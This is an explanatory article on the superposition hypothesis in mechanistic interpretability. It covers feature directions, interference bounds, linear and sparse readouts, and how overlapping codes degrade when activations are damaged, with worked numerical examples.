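# Superposition: how overlapping feature directions spread information through transformer activations

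## What superposition is and what it is meant to explain

Superposition is the hypothesis that a layer of a neural network can store more properties of its input than it has numbers to store them in, because each property corresponds to a direction in the space of the layer's activations and these directions can overlap. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies how trained networks compute internally, use the hypothesis to explain some puzzling facts about transformers, the type of network behind current language models.

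### Activation vectors, features and the additive model

A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token position, each layer holds an activation vector h, a list of m numbers, where m is the layer's width. Each layer contains an attention module, which brings in information from other positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at its own position. Both add their output to a running vector called the residual stream. Leaving out a normalisation step, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the stream after any layer as the token's initial embedding plus everything the attention modules and MLPs have added so far. For example, in a stream of width two, if the embedding is (1, 0), attention adds (0.5, 0.5) and the MLP adds (0, −0.2), the next layer receives (1.5, 0.3), a sum that doesn't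 show how much each component contributed.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "the text is in French" or "the text mentions a dog", with a value of zero when the property is absent. A more precise definition is hard to give. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three: any function of the input, any property a human can understand, and any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They used the last, though they conceded that it is slightly circular. The definition matters because whether a layer holds more features than dimensions depends on what counts as one feature.

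The additive model says how features make up an activation. Each of the d features has a direction wᵢ, a vector of m numbers, and a value fᵢ, and the activation is the weighted sum

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_d w_d.

Suppose that French has the direction (1, 0) and dog the direction (0.6, 0.8). A passage with a French value of 2 and a dog value of 1 then has the activation h = 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.6, 0.8). The simplest readout of a feature is the inner product of h with the feature's direction. For French this gives 2.6, and the extra 0.6 is interference from the dog feature. If the dog direction were (0, 1), at right angles to French, the readout would be exactly 2. But a plane can contain only two feature directions at right angles to each other, so any third feature has to overlap at least one of them.

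The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that real activations have this additive form, at least approximately. The features themselves need not be linear functions of the input. Deciding whether a text mentions a dog may take many nonlinear steps, but the last step, from feature values to activation, has to be linear. Elhage and colleagues expect linear representations partly because most of a network's computation consists of linear maps, and a neuron in the next layer can pick out a feature in a single step if the feature lies along a direction. They also cite the well-known finding that word embeddings support arithmetic such as king − man + woman ≈ queen.

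Barez and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the linear representation hypothesis, which says that linear features best represent every concept, from a weak version, which says this only of some concepts. The strong version has counterexamples. For example, days of the week and months of the year appear in some language models as circles in a two-dimensional subspace, though Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that correlated one-dimensional features squeezed into a layer could also produce a circle. Superposition needs only the weak version to hold for the features under study.

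Definitions of superposition differ slightly. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) requires that every feature direction in a group have a nonzero inner product with at least one other, and that a single decoder recover the value of every feature to within a stated tolerance. Without the recovery condition, a layer that had scrambled its features irreversibly would qualify. Elhage and colleagues (2022) instead test whether the d × d matrix of inner products between directions is non-invertible, which it always is when the number of features, d, exceeds the number of dimensions, m. Two overlapping directions in a layer with many unused dimensions can therefore meet the 2026 conditions and fail the 2022 test. The two definitions agree in the case of main interest, where d is greater than m and overlap is unavoidable.

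### The observations

The superposition hypothesis arose from the difficulty of interpreting individual neurons. Some neurons in image classifiers respond to one recognisable thing, such as curves, but such neurons seem to be rare in large language models. Most of the language model neurons that researchers have inspected are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several properties with no evident connection. Polysemantic neurons would be expected if a layer holds more features than neurons, because there are too few neurons for each feature to have its own.

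One token's activation also carries many properties. Between roughly 2015 and 2019, researchers trained many probes, which are simple classifiers that take an activation vector as input, and found that they could read syntactic categories, semantic roles, sentence length and much else from the same layer. Most coordinates in such a vector are nonzero, but interpretability researchers call activations sparse because only a few of the features a layer can represent are active at any given token.

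Gurnee and colleagues found single neurons that detect French text in the Pythia family of language models and switched them off. Shi and colleagues report that removing one French neuron raised the loss (the model's prediction error) by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters and by 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion. The larger model evidently did not depend much on that neuron. Superposition could explain this if the French direction runs across many neurons that each contribute a little. Several separate neurons that each detect French would explain the result equally well.

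### Three things that people mean by "distributed"

All of these observations invite the word "distributed", which covers at least three different situations.

- **Over coordinates.** A feature's direction has nonzero entries in many of the m positions of the vector, so that no single neuron holds it.
- **Over features.** The network represents something complex through several features that are active together, as with "red" and "square" for a red square.
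- **Over positions or layers.** Different tokens hold parts of the information, or copies of it, or a property takes shape over several layers. Barez and colleagues give the example of refusal: a language model may encode the concept across many layers and components, and a direction that steers refusal at one site need not be all there is of it.

Superposition concerns how feature directions share one activation vector, so it is directly relevant only to information within that vector. If a model still answers correctly after someone deletes a word from the prompt, the most likely reason is that the rest of the sentence implied the word, which doesn't require overlapping directions.

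### Mixed neurons without any overlap

Even within one vector, spread over coordinates and overlap between directions are separate matters. A rotation shows this in a few lines. Start with two features on the two neuron axes, French at (1, 0) and dog at (0, 1). Each neuron holds exactly one feature. Now turn both directions by 45 degrees, to about (0.71, 0.71) for French and (−0.71, 0.71) for dog. With French value f₁ and dog value f₂, the neurons hold

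- neuron 1: 0.71 f₁ − 0.71 f₂
- neuron 2: 0.71 f₁ + 0.71 f₂

Both neurons now change with both features, so each would look polysemantic if inspected alone. The inner product of the two directions is −0.5 + 0.5 = 0, so they are still at right angles, and the readout along the French direction still gives exactly f₁, with no interference. A suitable rotation can mix every neuron this way in a layer of any width. In the two-neuron example, losing one neuron now weakens both features instead of erasing one.

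Coordinates that mix several features are stronger evidence of superposition in some parts of a transformer than in others. In the residual stream they are almost no evidence, because one could apply any invertible linear map to a word embedding and the inverse map to the weights that read it, changing what every coordinate means without changing the model's behavior. Elhage and colleagues say such a space has no privileged basis. Inside an MLP, an activation function acts on each neuron separately, which encourages features to line up with neurons during training. Polysemantic neurons are therefore more surprising there and are somewhat stronger evidence.

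If a model represents more features than it has neurons, some of its neurons must be polysemantic. But Lecomte and colleagues showed that polysemantic neurons can also arise in training when there are no more features than neurons, so finding them does not establish superposition. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the inputs that most strongly activate a random direction seem to share a coherent pattern about as often as those for a trained neuron, which casts doubt on judging a neuron by its top examples. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much each competing explanation contributes to polysemanticity in a trained model. Barez and colleagues state that superposition remains a hypothesis in large language models.

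### Composition and superposition

People also confuse overlap between features with several features being active at once. Olah (2023) distinguishes them in *Distributed Representations*, using examples that Thorpe devised for neuroscience in 1989, in which on-off neurons represent coloured shapes. Four colours and four shapes, for example, give sixteen possible objects.

A local code uses sixteen neurons, one for each object. This requires many neurons, but it makes the code very flexible. The code can represent a red circle and a blue square at the same time, and a neuron in the next layer can respond to any subset of the objects, such as black circles and white triangles but not black triangles or white circles. The code also shows how linear probes can mislead. A probe for "red" would succeed by adding up the activations of the neurons for the four red objects, although nothing in the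 code represents red as such.

A compositional code uses eight neurons, four for colours and four for shapes, and a red square turns on two of them. Thorpe called this "semi-local". It needs fewer neurons than a code with one for each combination of colour and shape, but it loses information when two objects appear together, because a red circle beside a blue square turns on the same four neurons as a red square beside a blue circle. A linear neuron reading this code also cannot select only black circles and white triangles. The weights for black, circle, white and triangle would have to sum to more than twice the threshold for it to accept those two combinations, and to no more than twice the threshold for it to reject black triangles and white circles.

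A dense code can represent 16 objects with four neurons, because four on-off neurons have 2⁴ = 16 patterns and each object can have its own. Olah treats this as maximal superposition. The next layer cannot select most colours or shapes with a linear function, and the code cannot represent two objects at once, because their combined pattern already represents a single object.

Olah argues that these codes are distributed in two different ways, so they don't fit on a single scale from least to most distributed. Going from sixteen neurons to eight changes the features from whole objects to colours and shapes that combine. The four-neuron code uses whole objects as features again but packs them into fewer neurons. Both ways of saving neurons draw on the same 2ᵐ patterns available to m on-off neurons. Features that can combine freely need a distinct pattern for every combination, or 2ⁿ patterns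 for n features, so at most m such features fit. If features never occur together, each needs only one pattern, so as many as 2ᵐ fit, though reading them back takes a nonlinear step.

Sparsity makes intermediate codes possible. If at most three of 1,000 features are ever active together, there are about 167 million possible combinations. That is fewer than 2²⁸, so by this count alone 28 on-off neurons have enough patterns, whereas 1,000 would be needed if the features could combine freely. Fewer neurons are enough because combinations that never occur don't need patterns. The count doesn't show whether a network could read the features back with any simple operation. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) describes the regime as one with far fewer active features than neurons, far fewer neurons than features, and far fewer features than possible patterns of active features.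 Thorpe's remaining example, his "semi-distributed" code, is a small case of such a mixture. It represents green by neurons A and B together and square by D and E together. Colours share neurons with other colours, and shapes with other shapes, but a colour can still combine with a shape.

Composition alone is therefore enough to explain why a token's activation carries many properties, since a layer thousands of numbers wide has room for a few dozen active properties at right angles to each other. Directions would have to overlap if the total number of properties the layer represents, across all the text it processes, exceeds m. The terms are not always used this way. The same 2026 paper, for example, calls purple a superposition of red and blue when red and blue each have their own axis, which in Olah's terms is composition.

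### Where the idea came from

Most of the ideas behind superposition are old. In *Distributed Representations*, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) contrasted local representation, which uses one unit per entity, with a scheme in which each entity is a pattern over many units and each unit takes part in many entities. Different kinds of thing still need different modules in this scheme, and the spreading happens within a module. They observed that patterns at right angles to each other would prevent interference, but they did not want to prevent it entirely. If the patterns for chimpanzee and gorilla are similar, a network that learns that chimpanzees like onions automatically generalises this to gorillas. They treated interference and generalisation as the same effect, useful when the items are related and harmful when they are not. Olah instead attributes generalisation to composition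 and extra capacity to superposition, and holds that more of one tends to mean less of the other.

Graceful degradation comes from the same school, connectionism. Connectionists used the term for tolerance of both internal damage and poor input, and they pointed to Lashley's 1929 finding that removing brain tissue tends to lower performance gradually instead of deleting single abilities. The opening chapter of the collection that Rumelhart and McClelland (1986) edited gives an early illustration, a simulated memory for the members of two gangs. It retrieves the right person from a partly wrong description as long as the description doesn't fit somebody else better. The network has a separate unit for each person, and it tolerates errors because several clues converge on that unit, not because individuals are stored as overlapping patterns. This example fits the later use of the term badly,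 and it shows that even in the 1980s graceful degradation was not a reliable sign of distributed storage.

The additive model has a different origin in sparse coding, which represents each item as a sum of a few elements from a large dictionary. Olshausen and Field applied sparse coding to natural images in the 1990s, and Arora and colleagues applied it to word vectors in 2018. Arora and colleagues proved, under a simplified model of how text is generated, that the vector for a word with several senses, such as "bank", is approximately a sum of one vector per sense, weighted by how frequent each sense is. They then used sparse coding to recover the sense vectors. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of features in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, traces the modern idea of superposition to this line of work and to Goh's work on embeddings, and classifies superposition as one subtype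 of distributed representation.

Researchers lacked a network in which they could check for superposition directly until 2022, when Elhage and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, trained very small networks on artificial data. They had specified the data's features, so they could look up every direction and measure the overlaps. The toy networks did store more features than they had dimensions, but the team wrote that "it's very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Their results led other researchers to apply sparse autoencoders, which learn a large dictionary of directions from a model's activations, to language models.

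## How many feature directions fit in one layer

A layer of width m can fit at most m feature directions at right angles to one another. It can fit far more if the directions may overlap slightly, though interference limits how many features a readout can recover. The running example is a layer with m = 4,096 dimensions that represents d = 65,536 features, sixteen for each dimension, with k = 64 of them active on any one input. Each feature direction has length 1, and each active feature has the value 1.

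### Nearly orthogonal directions

The limit of m holds because any m directions at right angles to each other can serve as the axes of the layer's space. Another direction at right angles to all of them would have a coordinate of zero on every axis, so it would be the zero vector.

Far more feature directions fit in a layer if they can overlap slightly, because two random directions in a wide layer are almost always close to orthogonal. Suppose a coin flip sets each of the m entries of a direction to +1/√m or −1/√m. The overlap (inner product) of two such directions is then a sum of m terms, each +1/m or −1/m, which mostly cancel. The sum has mean zero and variance m × 1/m² = 1/m, so its standard deviation is 1/√m. In the running example this is 1/64, or about 0.016, so a typical pair is within one degree of a right angle.

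Some of the roughly 2.1 billion pairs among the 65,536 directions overlap more than this. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) show in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* that the chance of a given pair overlapping by more than μ is at most 2·exp(−mμ²/2). Summing this bound over all pairs shows that, with 99% probability, no two directions overlap by more than 0.115, an angle of about 83 degrees.

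The same bound guarantees the existence of a set of roughly exp(mμ²/4) directions in which no overlap exceeds μ. If μ is 0.1, that is about 28,000 directions for a width of 4,096 and about 780 million for a width of 8,192, since doubling the width squares the number. If μ is 0.2, a width of 4,096 is enough for about 6 × 10¹⁷ directions.

This exponential growth is usually credited to the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma of 1984, which states that any N points can be mapped into a space with a number of dimensions proportional to log N while barely changing the distances between them. *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality* (2025) uses the lemma to explain how a network could have more features than neurons. But the lemma is about pairs of directions, while an activation is a sum of many, and Shi and colleagues point out that separating every pair doesn't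 guarantee that the terms of a sum can be recovered.

### The Welch bound

Welch showed in 1974 that no arrangement of directions can push the worst overlap below a certain floor, which limits how much a careful arrangement can improve on a random one. The proof starts with a d × d matrix of all the inner products between directions.

- The diagonal entries are all 1, because each direction has length 1, so the eigenvalues of the matrix add up to d.
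- At most m eigenvalues are nonzero, because the directions lie in m dimensions.
- The squares of all the entries add up to the same total as the squares of the eigenvalues. That total is smallest when the m eigenvalues all equal d/m, which makes it d²/m.
- The diagonal accounts for d of this total, so the squared overlaps between different directions add up to at least d²/m − d = d(d − m)/m.

There are d(d − 1) off-diagonal entries, and the largest overlap cannot be smaller than the root of the mean square. Therefore

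largest overlap ≥ √((d − m) / (m(d − 1))).

For the running example, the bound is about 0.0151. Random directions have a root-mean-square overlap of 0.0156, so even a perfect arrangement would lower the typical overlap by only about 3%. It could lower the worst overlap much more, from about 0.1 to 0.015 at best, but reaching 0.015 would require every pair to overlap by the same amount.

The Welch bound doesn't limit the number of features by itself, because its lower bound on overlap never rises above 1/√m, or 0.0156 for m = 4,096 dimensions, however many directions are added. Random directions already have close to the lowest possible average overlap, so a network probably benefits more from changes in which features overlap than from a lower average. Features that rarely occur together can have nearly opposite directions with little interference.

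### Signal and interference

Substituting the additive model for h splits its inner product with a feature's own direction into two parts:

rᵢ = fᵢ + Σ fⱼ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩, with the sum over all j other than i.

The fᵢ is the signal and the sum is the interference. Inactive features drop out of the sum. If the directions are random, each overlap with wᵢ has mean zero and variance 1/m, and the overlaps are independent, so their variances add. With k active features of value 1, the interference has variance k/m and standard deviation

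√(k/m) = √(64/4,096) = 0.125.

The readout is therefore about 0 ± 0.125 for an inactive feature and about 1 ± 0.125 for an active one. (Only the other 63 features interfere with an active feature, but the difference is negligible.) If the active features have different values, the variance of the interference is the sum of their squared values divided by m, so one feature with a value of 8 interferes as much as 64 features with a value of 1 combined.

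The number of stored features, d, doesn't appear in this formula, but it matters because each inactive feature is another chance for an error. Suppose a feature counts as present when its readout exceeds 0.5, which is four standard deviations. Under a normal distribution, interference exceeds this about 3 times in 100,000. With 65,472 inactive features, an average of about two will falsely appear to be present on each input. A threshold of 0.6 works much better, giving a false positive on about one input in 20 and missing an active feature on about one input in 25. These rates assume that every active feature has the value 1. A feature with a value of 0.3 would usually fall below either threshold.

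Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, works out how wide a layer has to be for errors like these to be unlikely. For random directions and no other noise, a width of

m ≥ (2k/ε²) · ln(2d/δ)

is enough to keep all d readouts within ε of the true values, with probability at least 1 − δ. For an error of 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure, the running example would need about 8,400 dimensions, roughly twice what it has. With 4,096 dimensions, the formula covers about 31 active features instead of 64. The formula is somewhat pessimistic, as it adds up the chances of failure for every feature. In simulations with 40,000 trials per setting, up to 24 active features and widths from 64 to 512, Vompa found that a normal approximation to the interference predicted the observed failure rate well when failures were rare. Vompa calls the connection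 to language models speculative, because a trained network need not have random directions.

A readout can also use a vector other than the feature's own direction. In the earlier example, with French direction (1, 0) and dog direction (0.6, 0.8), the activation (2.6, 0.8) gave a French readout of 2.6 instead of 2. The vector (1, −0.75) has an inner product of 1 with French and 0 with dog, so its readout is 2.6 − 0.6 = 2. It avoids interference even though the two directions overlap, because there are only two features in two dimensions.

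More generally, interference depends on the overlap between the readout vector of one feature and the directions of the others. Garg and colleagues construct an extreme case by adding one large shared vector to every feature direction and a different shared vector, nearly orthogonal to the first, to every readout vector. The feature directions are then almost parallel, but a linear map can still read the features. A large overlap between two feature directions therefore does not by itself show that a network confuses the two features. The construction works only because the vectors are long. If all feature directions and readout vectors have length close to 1 and the readouts are accurate, different features must have nearly orthogonal directions.

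### Two features in one dimension

When d exceeds m, no choice of readout vectors removes all interference. Two small cases show what is lost. In the smaller one, a single dimension holds two independent features, each equal to 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Their directions are +1 and −1, so h = f₁ − f₂. The readout uses a ReLU, a common activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero, to estimate f₁ as ReLU(h) and f₂ as ReLU(−h).

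| Active features | h | Estimate of (f₁, f₂) |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | (0, 0), correct |
| first only | 1 | (1, 0), correct |
| second only | −1 | (0, 1), correct |
| both | 0 | (0, 0), both wrong |

The readout fails only when both features are active, which happens with probability p². A common measure of accuracy is R², which is 1 minus the mean squared error divided by the feature's variance. It equals 1 for a perfect readout and 0 for one that always guesses the average. Here the error is p² and the variance is p(1 − p), so

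R² = 1 − p²/(p(1 − p)) = 1 − p/(1 − p).

This is about 0.89 if each feature is active on a tenth of inputs and 0.99 if each is active on a hundredth, and approaches 1 as features become rarer.

A linear readout doesn't improve this way. Its best R² is the squared correlation between f₁ and h. Their covariance is p(1 − p), and the variance of h is 2p(1 − p), so the squared correlation is exactly 1/2 for every p. Both features contribute equally to h, and multiplying h by a constant cannot separate them.

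Whether sharing the dimension reduces the total error also depends on p. If the layer stored f₁ perfectly and always estimated f₂ as 0, the total error would be p. Sharing gives an error of 2p², which is smaller if p is below 1/2. If the layer instead stored f₁ perfectly and always estimated f₂ as its average, the error would be p(1 − p), and sharing would be better only for p below 1/3. The scheme also requires that the features are never negative, since a value of −1 for the first would be indistinguishable from a value of +1 for the second.

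The linear limit of 1/2 is a special case of a more general limit. Shi and colleagues show that if d features in m dimensions are uncorrelated and have equal variance, every linear readout leaves a total error of at least (d − m) times that variance. The average R² therefore cannot exceed m/d. This is 1/2 for two features in one dimension and only 1/16 in the running example, which seems inconsistent with an interference of just 0.125.

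R² is low because it compares errors with the variance of the feature, and rare features have very little variance. A feature active on one input in 1,024 has a variance of about 0.001, while the interference has a variance of 0.0156 and is present on every input. In the running example, a threshold of 0.6 removes nearly all of the interference and raises R² above 0.99. A low R² from a linear probe is therefore weak evidence that a feature is absent.

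### Three features in a plane

The second case has three directions in a plane at 120 degrees to each other: w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87). Every pair has an inner product of −1/2, which meets the Welch bound for three directions in two dimensions. Again, we assume that no feature has a negative value.

If only the first feature is active, with value t, the three inner products are t, −t/2 and −t/2. A ReLU sets the two negative ones to zero, which leaves (t, 0, 0). This recovers the feature values exactly for any value of t, even though there are more features than dimensions.

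If the first two features are both active with value 1, the inner products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, and the ReLU readout is (0.5, 0.5, 0). It picks out the correct features but halves their values. The original values can still be recovered, because the three directions divide the plane into three wedges, and if at most two features are active, a vector between w₁ and w₂ can only come from those two features. Solving for the first value gives the correct answer, (4r₁ + 2r₂)/3 = (2 + 1)/3 = 1. A readout that first identifies the active features can therefore recover values that the ReLU readout gets wrong.

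If all three features are active with value 1, then h = w₁ + w₂ + w₃ = (0, 0). But h is also (0, 0) when no feature is active, so no readout can distinguish the two cases. Adding the same amount to all three feature values never changes h. Sparsity makes these overlapping directions usable because it rules out the inputs that collide.

### One linear map or a search for the active features

The same difference between readouts appears in large layers, where it determines how the necessary width grows with k, the number of active features. Garg and colleagues ask how wide a layer must be for one fixed linear map to read every feature to within an error of ε, whichever k features are active and whatever values they take between −1 and 1.

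For a fixed ε, a width m of the order of k² log d is large enough to limit the interference from k active features to ε. At that width, no two random directions overlap by more than ε/k, so the total interference is at most k × ε/k = ε, even if all the contributions have the same sign.

Proving that no design can work with a much smaller width is harder. The proof considers a d × d matrix of every readout's response to every feature. Its diagonal entries must be close to 1, and its rank is at most m because every response passes through m numbers. A theorem by Alon shows that a matrix with ones on the diagonal and only tiny entries elsewhere has high rank. So if m is too small, any group of about d/(4k) features contains a pair that interferes by more than ε/k. Turán's theorem, from graph theory, then implies that there are enough such pairs for one readout to receive this much interference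 from each of at least 2k features. At least k of those contributions have the same sign, and activating just those k features gives an error larger than ε. This gives a lower bound on m of order (k²/log k) · log(d/k), almost as large as the width known to be enough.

Compressed sensing, which reconstructs sparse signals from few measurements, appears to give a much better answer. Candès, Romberg and Tao, and separately Donoho, showed in 2006 that a width of the order of k log(d/k) is enough to recover every sparse set of values exactly. Their readout is an optimisation procedure called basis pursuit. Of all the sets of feature values that would produce the observed h, it picks the one with the smallest sum of absolute values, which tends to have few active features.

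The two results are compatible because they are about different readouts of the same kind of activation. A fixed linear map reads each feature with the same weights whatever else is active, so it must tolerate the interference from every combination of active features. Basis pursuit solves for all the features together, so it can attribute part of h to one feature instead of counting it as evidence for another, as in the case of two active features in the plane. Vompa's formula for a linear readout also grows only in proportion to k, but for a different reason. It requires success with high probability for a given set of active features, and interference from random directions then mostly cancels.

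| Readout | When it must succeed | Growth of the width | Value at k = 64, d = 65,536 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One linear map | every choice of active features | k² log d | 45,400 |
| One linear map | a given choice, with high probability | k log d | 710 |
| Sparse optimisation | every choice of active features | k log(d/k) | 444 |

The numbers in the last column use natural logarithms and leave out constant factors, so they are not estimates of actual widths. The constants matter a lot for the linear map. With an error of 0.5, the argument above requires overlaps below 0.5/64, or about 0.008. That is about half the Welch bound at a width of 4,096, so no arrangement of the directions could keep every overlap that small. Random directions would need a width of about 880,000, far more than the 65,536 needed to give each feature its own axis. At a width of 4,096, the argument guarantees success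 for only about four active features.

The lower bound doesn't strictly apply to the running example either, since it requires more than 5k³/ε² features, or about 5.2 million. Both results describe how the width grows in very large layers with few active features, the case Garg and colleagues had in mind. A layer with the dimensions of the running example could still work on ordinary text, where the worst combinations may never occur.

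The guarantee for sparse optimisation also has conditions. Every small set of feature directions has to behave almost like an orthogonal set, a property called restricted isometry. Random directions have this property when the layer is wide enough, but the three directions in the plane don't, because they sum to zero. The directions also have to be known in advance. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) calls this assumption unrealistic for someone studying a trained network, who has to estimate the directions from the activations.

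It is also unclear whether a network could use such a procedure on its own activations. Elhage and colleagues note that their toy networks read features with only one linear map and one nonlinearity, which makes them much less powerful than compressed sensing algorithms. Garg and colleagues prove that adding a bias and a ReLU to a linear readout doesn't significantly reduce the width needed to detect on-off features for every choice of k. This is consistent with the one-dimensional case, where the ReLU greatly improved average performance but still failed when both features were active. Several layers might do better. Vompa cites a proof by Liu and colleagues that transformers can implement step-by-step algorithms for sparse recovery, and suggests that language models could pack features too densely for any linear probe to read, though how far they do so is unknown.

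### Precision

All these results treat activations as exact real numbers. With unlimited precision, width would hardly matter, since the successive digits of one coordinate could record any number of on-off features. Actual coordinates have a limited range and resolution. If each lies between −R and R, and values closer than δ are indistinguishable, Shi and colleagues give the number of states that the layer can distinguish as at most

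(1 + 2R/δ)ᵐ.

If each coordinate has 256 distinguishable levels, it can hold 8 bits, so the 4,096 coordinates in the running example can hold 32,768 bits. Specifying which 64 of the 65,536 features are active takes only about 728 bits, which would fit in 91 coordinates. Precision is therefore not the tightest limit in this example. Most of the extra width is needed so that a simple operation can read each feature.

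The count also helps explain the formula from compressed sensing. Specifying k active features out of d takes roughly k log₂(d/k) bits, or 640 here, and this expression has the same form as the width that sparse optimisation needs. A non-additive code could use even less width. For example, 128 coordinates could list the index number and value of each of the 64 active features. But a slight error in an index number would then select a different feature, whereas a slight error in a sum of directions changes each readout only slightly.

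### Storing features and computing new ones

Even if a layer stores an enormous number of features in a readable form, the next layer cannot use all of them separately. Each neuron in the next layer applies one linear readout, so 16,384 neurons apply only 16,384 readouts. A network also has to compute new features, such as "the text is in French and mentions a dog", rather than only copy existing ones forward.

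Adler and Shavit (2024) prove in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* that computing with features can require much more width than storing them. For d′ pairs of on-off features, their network must output, in a specified order, whether both features in each pair are active. Storing the outputs alone takes width of order log d′ if only a few are active at once. For a million outputs with at most two active, Vompa's formula gives about 306 dimensions, for an error of 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure.

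The lower bound on computation comes from a counting argument. One network design must be able to produce its d′ outputs in any order, given suitable weights. There are d′! possible orders, so the weights need about log₂(d′!) bits to specify one. For a million outputs, this is about 18.5 million bits, or more than one bit for each of the 16.8 million weights in a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix. If a network has a fixed number of layers, each with m² weights of limited precision, its width m must grow at least in proportion to √(d′ log d′). Ignoring constants, that is about 4,000 for a million outputs. Conversely, a network of width m can compute at most about m²/log m outputs in this way, although the number of features it could store grows exponentially with m.

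Adler and Shavit also construct a network that comes close to their lower bound. Its width is on the order of √d′ · log d′, and it handles inputs with at most two active features. Both its inputs and its outputs are in superposition, and it recovers the outputs exactly, which means many such networks can be chained without errors building up.

The lower bound applies to a design that must handle every order of the outputs. A layer built for a single fixed task can be smaller. Hänni and colleagues designed a layer that computes the AND of every pair among d features. Each neuron receives input from a random subset of the features and becomes active when at least two of them are present. Averaging the neurons connected to both features in a pair shows whether both are present. For a fixed number of active features, the required width grows as log⁸ d if each input feature has its own axis, and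 roughly as √d if the inputs are themselves in superposition. But Shi and colleagues calculate that log₂⁸ d is already about 2.5 × 10¹⁰ for a million features, so the construction gives no useful estimate of the width a real network would need.

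## What overlapping directions predict when an activation is corrupted

If a feature's direction runs across thousands of coordinates, damage to a few of them should weaken the feature without erasing it. Performance that falls in proportion to damage is called graceful degradation. According to a calculation for the running example, superposition only partly explains it, because the gradual loss comes from spreading each feature over many coordinates, while the overlap between directions makes the layer less tolerant of damage.

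The layer again has m = 4,096 dimensions and d = 65,536 features with random directions, and k = 64 features are active, each with a value of 1. All the error counts for this layer come from calculations that assume random directions, and a trained network could behave differently.

### Added noise

The sum of 64 nearly orthogonal directions of length 1 has a length of about √64 = 8. Suppose that noise adds a random vector of length 8r, so that r is the size of the noise relative to the activation. The inner product of this vector with any one feature direction has a standard deviation of 8r/√4,096 = 0.125r. Interference from the other active features already contributes 0.125. The two are independent, so their variances add, and the readout has a standard deviation of

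0.125 × √(1 + r²).

A threshold of 0.5 is then 4/√(1 + r²) standard deviations from both 0 and 1, which gives these average numbers of errors per input.

| Relative noise r | Standard deviation | Active features missed, of 64 | Inactive features falsely active, of 65,472 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.125 | 0.002 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.140 | 0.01 | 11 |
| 1 | 0.177 | 0.15 | 150 |
| 2 | 0.280 | 2.4 | 2,400 |

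Even when the noise has the same norm as the activation (r = 1), all 64 active features almost always read above the threshold. But more than two-thirds of the features above the threshold are actually inactive, because there are about a thousand times as many inactive features as active ones and each readout is equally likely to be wrong in either case.

Misses rise slowly with noise only if the signal keeps its original size, but transformers usually rescale an activation to a standard length before a module reads it. Noise with r = 1 lengthens the vector by a factor of √2, so rescaling shrinks the signal to 0.71 and brings the standard deviation back to 0.125. With the threshold still at 0.5, about two features are falsely active at every noise level, but the readout misses about 3 of the 64 active features at r = 1 and 42 at r = 2.

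The calculation treats interference as normally distributed, which is a close approximation for random directions. *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) derives the exact distribution for directions with normally distributed entries and a random set of active features. For a given activation length, the readouts of inactive features are independent normal variables. Their standard deviation is √(k/m) times a factor shared by all of them, which depends on the length and varies by about 1% at a width of 4,096.

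### Zeroed coordinates

Now suppose that a fraction q of the 4,096 coordinates, chosen at random, become zero. If every entry of a direction is +1/64 or −1/64, each coordinate contributes equally to the readout of an active feature, so the signal falls from 1 to exactly 1 − q. The interference is a sum of random terms over the same coordinates. Its variance also falls by a factor of 1 − q, so its standard deviation falls only by √(1 − q). The ratio of signal to interference is therefore

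(1 − q) / (0.125 × √(1 − q)) = 8 × √(1 − q).

The ratio declines slowly, from 8 to 5.7 when half of the coordinates are lost and to 3.6 when 80% are lost. If the threshold moves down with the signal, to (1 − q)/2, then zeroing a fraction q of the coordinates has the same effect as adding noise with r² = q/(1 − q). The table's rows for r = 0.5, 1 and 2 therefore also give the errors after 20%, 50% and 80% of the coordinates are lost.

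If the threshold instead stays at 0.5, the readout misses about 2 of the 64 active features when 30% of the coordinates are gone, 32 when half are gone, and nearly all when 70% are gone. The information declines just as slowly as before, but the signal drops below the fixed threshold. Rescaling the vector to its original length helps only partly, because it multiplies the signal by 1/√(1 − q), which raises it to √(1 − q) rather than 1. When half the coordinates are gone, this is 0.71, the same as for noise with r = 1.

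### The same damage to three codes

Comparing this layer with two codes that have no overlap separates the effect of spreading from the effect of overlap. Each code can store only 4,096 features. The first gives each feature its own neuron. The second rotates the first, so its 4,096 directions are still at right angles, but every coordinate of each direction is +1/64 or −1/64.

In the code with one neuron per feature, a failed neuron removes its own feature and leaves the others at full strength. If half of the neurons fail, about 32 of the 64 active features are lost. The features don't interfere with each other, so no inactive feature appears active.

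In the rotated code, all active features fall to 1 − q together. Zeroing coordinates also creates some interference, because it removes some of the positive and negative terms that otherwise cancel exactly in the inner product of two directions. This interference has a standard deviation of 0.125 × √(q(1 − q)), or about 0.06 when half the coordinates are zeroed, compared with 0.09 for the overlapping code.

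| Code | Features stored | No damage | 50% zeroed | 80% zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron per feature | 4,096 | no errors | 32 missed, 0 false | 51 missed, 0 false |
| Rotated, no overlap | 4,096 | no errors | 0.002 missed, 0.1 false | 1.5 missed, 92 false |
| Overlapping | 65,536 | 0.002 missed, 2 false | 0.15 missed, 150 false | 2.4 missed, 2,400 false |

The table again assumes 64 active features and a threshold that moves with the signal. The rotated code degrades no more than the overlapping code at any level of damage. The overlapping code produces more false activations partly because it has sixteen times as many features that could be wrong. But its error rate per inactive feature is also higher, by a factor of about 70 at half damage.

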